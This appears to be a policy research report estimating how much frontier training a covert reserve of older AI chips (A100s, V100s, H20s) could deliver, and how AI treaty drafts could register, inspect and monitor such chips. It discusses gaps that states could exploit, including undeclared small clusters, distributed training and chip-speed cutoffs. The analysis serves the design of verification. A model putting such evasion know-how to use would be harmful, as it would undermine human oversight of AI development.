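Inspectors at the declared cluster might notice outside rollouts, because the cluster would receive a steady stream of answers that its own chips had not generated and would have to send out new weights every few steps. Producing synthetic data elsewhere requires no such ongoing exchange, so inspectors would have to ask where the training text came from.

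## A combined estimate: what share of a current frontier run the old fleet could deliver

Old chips are best suited to rollouts and data generation, but the simplest measure of a covert reserve is the share of a frontier training run it could complete on its own. Estimating that share requires the size of such a run, which leading developers no longer publish, and a discount for old chips that are broken, already in use or poorly connected.

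### The size of a frontier run

The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours, equal to about 103,000 H100s running for 100 days. To deliver 5e26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to reach 57 percent of their 16-bit peak or 29 percent of their 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure is very high for such a large cluster, so either xAI did much of the work in FP8 or the FLOP estimate is somewhat too high. An older Epoch AI list puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, which leaves little room for the increase Epoch AI assumes between the two models.

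Estimates for other companies' models are less reliable. When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90 percent range 1.1 to 5.0). Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 FLOP, "speculative."

No public FLOP estimate appears to exist for any flagship model of 2026. The best clue is *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the company pretrained GPT-6 Astra, its largest training project so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If these were GB200 chips running at the speed NVIDIA reached on DeepSeek-V3, 100,000 of them would deliver 9e26 FLOP in 100 days. The same number of H100s would deliver about 3e26 FLOP in that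 time.

Extending the historical trend gives a much larger number. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Seventeen months of growth from Grok 4 at the fivefold annual rate would bring the frontier to about 5e27 FLOP in December 2026.

That is probably too high, because a 5e27 run would occupy all of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center at 1.5 million H100e, for more than three months. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* describes how GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI got more from improving the model after pretraining.

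The estimates below take 1e27 FLOP as the size of a current frontier run, with a range of 5e26 to 5e27. The central figure is more likely to be too low than too high, and if it is too low, the estimates overstate the importance of old chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Joshua You of Epoch AI says a 1e27 run would need at least 200,000 GPUs. On A100s at 25 percent utilization, the same run would need 1.5 million chips for 100 days, which is more than four-fifths of the A100s that probably still work.

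### From chips held to FLOP

The calculation extends the earlier formula with two extra steps:

**FLOP = chips held × share working × share withdrawn from other use × peak speed × utilization × seconds**

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s China bought legally | 210,000 | 319,000 | 630,000 |
| A100s and A800s sold worldwide | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 3.0 million |
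| Share still working | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| Share withdrawn from other use | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Duration (days) | 60 | 100 | 270 |

The share of chips still working is based on mean lifetimes of 5, 7 and 9 years. China's purchases should be discounted in the same way, because ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. The figures exclude the roughly 35,000 A100s that smugglers may have added.

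No study measures the share that a government could withdraw from other use, so the value in that row is a judgment. Most old chips have paying users. In September 2026, customers were renting 90 percent of the A100s that clouds offered on demand. The chips are also scattered. The largest known A100 cluster in China, High-Flyer's, held about 3 percent of the country's legal purchases. Reaching the central value of 30 percent would mean gathering almost nine times as many chips as that cluster held.

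The lower limit on duration, 60 days, is about as long as OPT-175B took to train. The upper limit comes from Epoch AI's estimate that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. A state that could not get new chips would have less reason to wait, but its old chips would keep failing.

For China, the central values give:

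319,000 × 0.93 × 0.30 ≈ 89,000 chips

89,000 × 312 trillion × 0.25 × 8.64 million ≈ 6.0e25 FLOP

The next table repeats this for the other cases. The 10,000 and 100,000 A100s are working chips that their owner has already set aside, so only utilization and duration vary.

| Case | Chips in the run, central | Low (FLOP) | Central (FLOP) | High (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 10,000 | 2.4e24 | 6.7e24 | 2.5e25 |
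| 100,000 A100s | 100,000 | 2.4e25 | 6.7e25 | 2.5e26 |
| China's purchases | 89,000 | 3.1e24 | 6.0e25 | 9.5e26 |
| World stock | 530,000 | 2.2e25 | 3.6e26 | 4.5e27 |

The low and high columns for China differ by a factor of about 300 because each assumes that every input errs in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer range is about fourfold either way, or 1.4e25 to 2.5e26 FLOP.

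Simpler calculations give totals larger than 6.0e25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 A100s would deliver 1.1e26 FLOP in 100 days. China's purchases would deliver 3.4e26 FLOP if every chip worked and the government could pool them all. Most of the drop from 3.4e26 to 6.0e25 comes from assuming that 70 percent of the working chips stay with their present users.

Only the first case is close in size to known A100 runs. There is no public record of 89,000 old chips working together, let alone 530,000, and no government controls the whole stock.

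### Shares of a frontier run

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are useful comparisons because both were leading models in their time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3e24 FLOP.

| Case, central estimate | Share of a 1e27 run | If the frontier is 5e26 | If the frontier is 5e27 | GPT-4 runs | DeepSeek-V3 runs |
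|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 2 |
| 100,000 A100s | 7% | 13% | 1.3% | 3 | 20 |
| China's purchases | 6% | 12% | 1.2% | 3 | 18 |
| World stock | 36% | 71% | 7% | 17 | 108 |

Even China's 6.0e25 FLOP would fall short of 1e26 FLOP, which Grok 3 was the first model to pass in February 2025. If the trend reported by Epoch AI has held, about 30 models should have passed that level by the start of 2027.

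V100s barely change these numbers. About 300,000 probably still work worldwide. If their owners freed 30 percent of them and ran them at 15 percent utilization for 100 days, they would add 1.5e25 FLOP to the world total, or 4 percent. China's 60,000 or so would add 2.9e24 FLOP to China's total, or 5 percent. Even with every input at its high value, V100s add only 7 percent to the world total. They would probably add less in practice, because the V100 lacks BF16 and could not easily join a run designed for A100s.

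### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for China and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | China's share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the frontier run | 5e26 | 5e27 | 12% down to 1.2% |
| Share withdrawn from other use | 10% | 60% | 2% to 12% |
| Duration | 60 days | 270 days | 4% to 16% |
| Chips bought | 210,000 | 630,000 | 4% to 12% |
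| Utilization | 15% | 35% | 4% to 8% |
| Share still working | 60% | 99% | 4% to 6% |

The percentage depends most on the size of the frontier run, which changes it by a factor of ten. The total FLOP depends most on the share of chips a government could withdraw, which is also the input with the least evidence. Chip lifetimes matter least, although they account for most of the uncertainty about how many V100s survive. A survey of who uses A100s, and in what size of cluster, would therefore improve this estimate more than a better study of chip failures.

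The definition of an old chip could matter as much as several of these inputs. Counting Huawei's Ascend 910B as old would almost triple China's 16-bit capacity, though the FLOP delivered might not rise as much.

All these shares fall over time. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year, a reserve equal to 6 percent of a frontier run today would equal 1.2 percent after one year and 0.24 percent after two, even if no chips failed. If a treaty held frontier runs at their present size, the reserve's share would fall only as its chips wore out.

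### What better methods do for old chips

A small share of a frontier run's compute can still produce a strong model, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls threefold in a year, 1e25 FLOP this year can train a model as capable as one that needed 3e25 FLOP last year.

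Nobody knows the rate well. The estimates that Epoch AI collects mostly range from 3× to 20× a year, and their error bars together span 1.1× to 300×. Researchers usually have to infer the rate from models whose compute is uncertain and from benchmarks that are useful only briefly. The article's own guess is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, and the article says this guess might change from day to day.

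Applied to the three years since the end of 2023, these rates give very different results for the 6.7e24 FLOP that 10,000 A100s could deliver:

| Yearly progress | Gain over three years | Equivalent in 2023 methods (FLOP) | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8-fold | 5.4e25 | 2.6 |
| 3× | 27-fold | 1.8e26 | 9 |
| 10× | 1,000-fold | 6.7e27 | 320 |

The last row is hard to believe for pretraining. A writer at Epoch AI has a similar doubt about a longer period. Tenfold efficiency gains every year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two models' designs are not that different.

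The first two rows are easier to support with examples. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and came out 21 months later, with better results on coding and mathematics. If the two models had been equal, that would imply progress of 2.9× a year. In another example, from Epoch AI, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a standard knowledge test, which works out to progress of between 2× and 5× a year.

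So 10,000 A100s could probably train a model better than the original GPT-4, even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval. This assumes their owner has data and engineers nearly as good as those of the best open developers.

The leading labs benefit from the same progress, so it does not raise a reserve's share of a frontier run. It does help in estimating how far behind the reserve would be. If frontier compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 10×, the two together improve the frontier 50-fold a year. The delay is then:

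**years behind = ln(frontier compute / reserve compute) / ln(yearly compute growth × yearly software progress)**

For 10,000 A100s, the ratio is about 150 and the delay is 1.3 years, or 2.2 years at 2× software progress. Under the central estimate for China, the delays at the same two rates are 9 and 15 months. These delays are probably too short, because they assume the reserve's owner knows everything the leading labs know.

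### Gains that depend on scale

The main objection to this reasoning is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. The changes that help equally at every size together gave less than a tenfold gain.

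Epoch AI describes one of the experiments, in which a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the curves to 1e23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. But the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, so that figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

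For old chips, the objection is weaker than it seems. Even 10,000 A100s could do a run 67 times as large as the 1e23 FLOP where that extrapolation ends, and such a run would get most of the gains it describes. The two largest gains were the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both came before GPT-4's release, so neither explains much of the progress since. Later methods may still work best at 1e27 FLOP, in which case a reserve would fall further behind than the formula implies.

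The source of the gains matters as well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they produced a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9× a year, slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

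Gains from better data carry over to old hardware, since a dataset works as well on an A100 as on a B200, but they may not carry over to larger runs. Patel and Han tested only up to 1e19 FLOP, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small models most because large ones can tolerate weaker text. They also think that much of the work on model design made larger runs possible, for example by preventing training from diverging or moving data more efficiently. Some of those methods, such as FP8 training and the latest attention routines, depend on new hardware. The A100's lower utilization on mixture-of-experts models already accounts for part of the loss from not having them, so subtracting that part again would count it twice.

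Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can save even more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the compute, though that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A state with old chips could use distillation to catch up with the best models it can query or download, but it would be much less useful for overtaking them.

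### The acceleration of 2026

Progress may have sped up this year. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, of 13 of its base models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

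More compute also lowers the error, so a sevenfold change in this slope does not mean that software progress is seven times as fast. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI solved problems that had held back its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then scaled up its compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the scores, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

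If most of the improvement came from more compute, old chips are now further from matching the frontier. If it came from better methods, an A100 cluster could benefit too, once those methods spread beyond OpenAI. The same data show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Much of that work consists of generating and scoring rollouts, so a reserve could have contributed to it with far less than 1e27 FLOP.

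## Treaty proposals and verification studies: whether older chips must be counted

The central estimate is that 100,000 A100s could complete about 7 percent of a current frontier run. But a treaty would set its own limit, and the published proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. A university machine could exceed the lowest limit, while exceeding the highest would take about half of the world's working A100s.

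### The published limits, converted into old chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty. It bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and more than 1e23 FLOP of further training on models that predate it, and it requires approval and monitoring above 1e22 FLOP. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues give 1e25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. They describe it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, though Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban.

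Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) uses an example limit of 1e27, with registration above 1e25. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same two figures for *A Narrow Path* (2025), a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

The table shows how many old chips could reach each limit in 100 days. The last column uses the central estimate of utilization for a large mixture-of-experts model.

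| Limit (FLOP) | A100s at 40% utilization | V100s at 40% | A100s at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 930 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| 1e25 | 9,300 | 23,000 | 15,000 |
| 1e27 | 930,000 | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |

Berzelius, a Swedish university machine with 752 A100s, would reach 1e24 FLOP in about four months at 40 percent utilization. China has roughly 330,000 working A100s and A800s, which is about 350 times the number needed to reach 1e24 FLOP and 35 times the number needed for 1e25, but about a third of the number needed for 1e27.

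Scher and colleagues count operations either in the format used or as FP16 equivalents, whichever is higher, so using FP8 does not lower a run's count. Their definition covers all the operations a run performs, which seems to include arithmetic repeated to save memory. If that repetition adds a third to the count, a run reaches the limit after a quarter less useful training.

Some proposals also limit cluster size. Scher and colleagues require states to put any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. A set exceeds this limit if either its total speed or its total memory is greater than that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory. The next table gives the smallest number of each older chip that the rule covers.

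| Chip | By speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 127 | 81 |
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 41 |
| A100, 40 GB | 51 | 33 |
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 |

Two eight-chip servers with 80 GB A100s are therefore exactly at the threshold, and one more chip would exceed it. But only the treaty's definitions mention memory. The article on registering chips and the appendix on finding them refer only to computing capacity, and by that measure an owner could leave three times as many 80 GB A100s undeclared.

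Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size, training in FP8 at 50 percent utilization, would need 7.3 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24. Fifty-one A100s, which lack FP8, would need 15 days and four years for the same totals. The limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training of existing models is easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days and 51 A100s in 145, so a cluster just within the speed rule could exceed the training limit within months.

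The speed limits in the other two proposals are much higher. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a license above 1e17 FLOP/s and bans anything above 1e19 FLOP/s. These limits equal the combined peak 16-bit speed of about 320 and 32,000 A100s. Aguirre's example cap for running a model, 1e20 FLOP/s, equals the speed of 320,000 A100s, or nearly all the A100s in China.

### Definitions that leave old chips out

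These limits apply only to what a treaty defines as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues set no minimum speed for a single chip. They include any chip designed mainly for AI and add up the computing power of the whole cluster, so V100s count. But they leave the exact definition to an annex, and its drafters might borrow one from export law. Scher and Thiergart do this in their verification study, using the US criteria of total performance, performance density and marketing for data centers.

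A minimum total processing performance (TPP) would divide the older and slower chips as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Minimum of 4,800 | Minimum of 4,000 | Minimum of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 6,128 | counted | counted | counted |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | counted | counted | counted |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | counted | counted | counted |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | left out | counted | counted |
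| Amazon Trainium1 | 3,040 | left out | left out | counted |
| NVIDIA H20 | about 2,370 | left out | left out | counted |
| V100 | 2,000 | left out | left out | counted |
| Google TPU v3 | 1,968 | left out | left out | left out |

Dean set the 4,000 threshold for a forecast rather than a treaty. He also requires a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) of at least 4. The V100's is about 2.5, so it fails that test too.

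A treaty that copied the US rule of October 2022 in full, including its minimum link speed, would also leave out the roughly 121,000 A800s that China bought, because their links are slower than that minimum.

Leaving out the H20 would matter far more than leaving out the V100. China's stock of about 1.5 million H20s together has roughly 30 times the 16-bit computing power of its working V100s. A minimum of 2,000 would cover both chips, but also many gaming cards. A treaty could exclude gaming cards by combining a low minimum with the data-center criterion, or by listing the covered models by name.

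### What the drafts require of existing chips

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed rules for chips that owners already have. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must submit a register of its covered clusters that lists the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work.

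Broken and surplus chips stay on the register and are counted as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This rule suits old hardware because an owner could otherwise explain a missing A100 by claiming it had failed.

The other proposals do less about existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the one by Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored facilities. Their table of methods for finding hidden sites lists no methods for two of the four proposals with numerical limits, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by Aguirre.

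Old clusters would also come late in the search that Scher and colleagues describe, which starts with the largest sites:

| Deadline | Clusters larger than | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100e | 31,700 |
| Day 10 | 1,000 H100e | 3,170 |
| Day 100 | 100 H100e | 317 |
| Two years | 16 H100e | 51 |

No named A100 cluster is large enough to fall under the first-day deadline. Meta's Research SuperCluster, Leonardo and Perlmutter would follow by day 10, or sooner if newer chips at the same site moved them up. The two-year deadline conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty article, but it is more believable for small A100 clusters.

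### The case for counting them

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. If a run of 1e24 FLOP is dangerous, 930 A100s are enough to carry it out, however many newer chips inspectors are monitoring. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy the United States or China, since each would assume the other was hiding chips.

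The numbers support this argument for the lower limits. At 25 percent utilization, a mid-sized state with 10,000 A100s could do six runs of 1e24 FLOP in 100 days. If China withdrew 30 percent of its A100s from other work, it could do six runs of 1e25 FLOP. Neither reserve would be close to enough for a run of 1e27 FLOP.

A high limit might not stay high, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model matched earlier ones with less compute. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about threefold a year. If a treaty started at 1e27 FLOP and lowered its limit at that rate, the number of A100s needed to break it would fall much faster than the number still working:

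| December | Limit (FLOP) | A100s needed | A100s still working | Runs they could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1e27 | 930,000 | 1.8 million | 2 |
| 2028 | 1.1e26 | 103,000 | 1.1 million | 11 |
| 2030 | 1.2e25 | 11,400 | 0.3 million | 28 |

The table assumes a mean chip lifetime of 7 years and 40 percent utilization for 100 days. Chip failures would then offset better methods only if methods improved by less than about 1.5-fold a year. Even the slow rate of 1.9-fold a year that Patel and Han measured in small models exceeds that. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research that drives these gains. If the ban worked, the limit could stay the same and the old chips would matter less as they failed.

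### The case for exempting them

All the V100s and A100s ever sold account for about 2 percent of the computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. Inspectors with a limited budget would cover far more computing power by watching new data centers than by tracking these older chips. This is a good reason to inspect new data centers first, but it does not address the argument about absolute numbers.

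The claim that old chips contribute little to a large run is stronger when the limit is 1e27 FLOP. At 25 percent utilization, all of China's A100s together would need about 450 days, and Epoch AI thinks a run stops making economic sense after nine months. Only the United States has enough A100s to finish within nine months, and it would need more than half of them. No developer is known to have trained a model on close to that many old chips. The claim fails at 1e25 FLOP, which Leonardo's A100s could reach in about four months if its owner could use the whole machine. The claim also leaves out rollouts, which a limit on training compute might not count.

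Ageing shrinks the reserve of older chips only slowly. According to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, AI chips typically have a lifecycle of "only a few years". That may be how long the largest companies keep them, but CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029. By the central estimate, about 300,000 A100s would still work at the end of 2030, enough for more than 300 simultaneous runs of 1e24 FLOP each.

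The best argument for exempting older chips is the cost of registering them. Owners outside China and the five largest US cloud companies bought about 0.7 million A100s, and only 28,000 of those are in named clusters. The rest would occupy about 10,000 sites if they sit in groups of 64, or about 1,300 if the average group has 500. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Nobody has measured the distribution of cluster sizes, so the cost could differ by a factor of ten.

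Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracks all new production, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only when a state joins. After that, the main task is to keep the register current.

### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

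These numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so they probably measure computing power and not physical chips. If so, a million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents could be more than three million A100s or far fewer Blackwell chips. "Traced" also overstates what is known, because Epoch AI estimates how many chips each company bought and has no list of serial numbers. At the time of the comparison, Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the total to specific facilities, though its database has grown since.

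The ownership data start in 2022, after NVIDIA had sold nearly all the V100s and about 0.9 million A100s, so they leave out roughly 1.6 million of the 2.6 million old chips sold. The omitted chips have about 370,000 H100e of computing power, less than 2 percent of the 20.2 million H100e, so adding them would hardly change the 78 percent figure. But that figure would be of almost no help to an inspector looking for V100s and early A100s.

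### Finding the chips and proving what became of them

Declarations are the obvious starting point, and sales records are the main way to check them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors for "the previous few years". If a treaty took effect in 2027, three years of records would leave out almost every A100, and five years would leave out more than half. The records would have to go back to 2017 to include the first V100s.

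Even complete sales records would leave some chips unaccounted for, because nobody issued certificates for those that owners scrapped before the treaty. About 0.4 million of the 0.7 million V100s sold have probably stopped working, so a state that declared few V100s might be telling the truth. Only about 0.1 million A100s are unaccounted for in this way so far, but the number would reach about 0.8 million by the end of 2028. Governments could keep it from growing by registering A100s and recording their disposal now, before they agree on any limits.

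Resale also leaves gaps in the record. Scher and colleagues ask states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent (at least four A100s or eight V100s). This would cover the dealers in China who handle dozens of chips a month, but not sales of single cards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a fuller registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction, as nuclear accounting does for uranium. This works well for new chips from a few factories, but an old chip could enter the registry only when someone declared or found it.

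Inspectors can settle many doubts by visiting. Scher and colleagues note that people inside a data center can tell at once what kind of building they are in, and Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the declared chips. The chance of catching at least one false declaration is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of sites with a false declaration)^(number of visits)**

If 1 percent of listed sites had false declarations, inspectors who visited 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To find unlisted sites, they would need purchase records, satellite images or tips from employees. Satellite images are unlikely to reveal a site that draws only 0.7 MW, which is what 930 A100s need.

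Inspectors would also need permission to enter a site. Scher and colleagues give a council of the United States and China the power to approve challenge inspections, and require consensus for the council's proactive decisions. Either country could therefore block a search of its own sites, unless the detailed inspection rules override the consensus requirement.

Buying chips back would avoid some of these disputes. At Standard Mobile Company's used prices, all 1.8 million working A100s would cost $5 billion to $8 billion, and China's $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. Many owners would ask for more because an A100 can earn its used price in about a year. A large buyer would also push prices up. Scher and colleagues also propose paying a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them outside the treaty.

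Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and small firms that move their chips into large data centers. These incentives would reach the owners who are hardest for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying all AI chips because people would lose the benefits of using them. That objection is weaker for V100s, which earn little more than their electricity costs.

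### Monitoring chips that have no security features

After finding the chips, inspectors still need to know what the chips are doing. The V100 and A100 lack the H100's confidential computing, so monitoring has to depend mostly on external equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers existing performance counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers built them for debugging and owners can reach them through the firmware. Owners can also refuse to install updates that report a chip's location. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling these updates with security patches, but this gives V100 owners little incentive now that NVIDIA is winding down support.

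Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that inspectors could add to existing hardware:

1. Network taps record the data that passes between servers.
2. The taps send the inspectors only signed hashes, short fingerprints that identify the data without revealing them. The owner stores the data.
3. Inspectors pick random samples, and the owner must provide data that match the fingerprints.
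4. A computer with no outside connection repeats the sampled work and releases only the result that both sides agreed to disclose.

Guards and cameras protect the monitoring system's wiring. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. That target is hard to meet for old chips because they are worth less. Ten percent of a $250,000 H100 server is $25,000, about the used price of all eight A100s in an older server. If monitoring equipment costs the same for both servers, replacing the A100s with fewer new chips might be cheaper than monitoring them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that some insecure chips may need replacing, though it finds that network taps and power sensors could work with existing chips.

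A cruder method is to limit the network. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and an outside connection fast enough to send text but too slow to share gradients. This works with any chip and is most effective with slow ones. At 40 percent utilization, 128 isolated A100s would need about two years to reach 1e24 FLOP, compared with four months for 128 H100s using FP8. Training methods that need little communication, such as DiLoCo, would weaken the limit, so inspectors would have to set the outside bandwidth very low.

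If none of these methods gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. For V100s, this may be the most practical choice from the start.

### Rules between full counting and exemption

A treaty could count some old chips and ignore the rest. The table shows what each counting rule would leave uncounted and how much training those chips could do in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, which is probably too high for large groups of V100s and H20s.

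| Rule | Example of what it leaves out | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Count A100s but not V100s | China's 60,000 working V100s | 2.6e25 |
| Count chips with a TPP of 4,000 or more | The same V100s and China's 1.5 million H20s | 7.9e26 |
| Count clusters above 1,000 H100e | One cluster of 3,170 A100s | 3.4e24 |
| Count clusters above 100 H100e | One cluster of 317 A100s | 3.4e23 |
| Count clusters above 16 H100e, by speed | One cluster of 50 A100s | 5.4e22 |
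| Allow 10,000 undeclared A100s | 10,000 A100s | 1.1e25 |

Counting A100s but not V100s is reasonable with a limit of 1e27 FLOP and probably with 1e25. At a more realistic 15 percent utilization, all of China's V100s together would deliver just under 1e25 FLOP. With a limit of 1e24, about 6,200 V100s would be enough to exceed it, so the treaty would have to count them too. The rule should name the chips it exempts, because a cutoff based on chip speed that excluded the V100 would also exclude the H20.

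Counting only clusters above a minimum size spares small owners, and the minimum can be set from the training limit. A cluster of 317 A100s (100 H100e) would need about 290 days to reach 1e24 FLOP, and one of 1,000 H100e would need the same time to reach 1e25. The weakness is that several clusters could train a model together. Researchers have matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of a model at separate sites, though only with much smaller models. Eight clusters of 317 A100s could reach 1e24 FLOP in 37 days, while eight clusters of 50 would need about 230 days.

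Scher and colleagues added their memory rule to prevent this kind of distributed training. Under the rule, eight undeclared groups could each have only 16 of the larger A100s and would need about two years. The rule also limits model size, since 1,280 GB holds at most 80 billion parameters during ordinary training. There is therefore good reason to keep the memory rule in a treaty with a 1e24 limit, even though it requires owners of three A100 servers to register.

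The third option is to allow a fixed margin for undeclared stock, since some chips will escape the count. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would otherwise take 100 days should therefore take at least 10,000 days on undeclared chips. At 40 percent utilization, that allows a margin of 9 A100s for a limit of 1e24 FLOP, 93 for 1e25 and 9,300 for 1e27. Only the last margin is large enough to be useful to a national government.

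Even a margin of 9,300 chips is far smaller than the uncertainty about how many chips a country has. Estimates of China's working A100s and A800s range from 240,000 to 500,000, so inspectors could not tell from national totals whether China had stayed within the margin. They could still use the margin to judge individual discoveries. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse if one side treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and treating forgotten A100s in a warehouse that way would carry the same risk. Under a limit of 1e27 FLOP, a state that found 500 of them could register them without penalty. If the limit were 1e24 FLOP, the same chips could complete a banned run in about six months, so inspectors would need to see them and establish what they had been used for.
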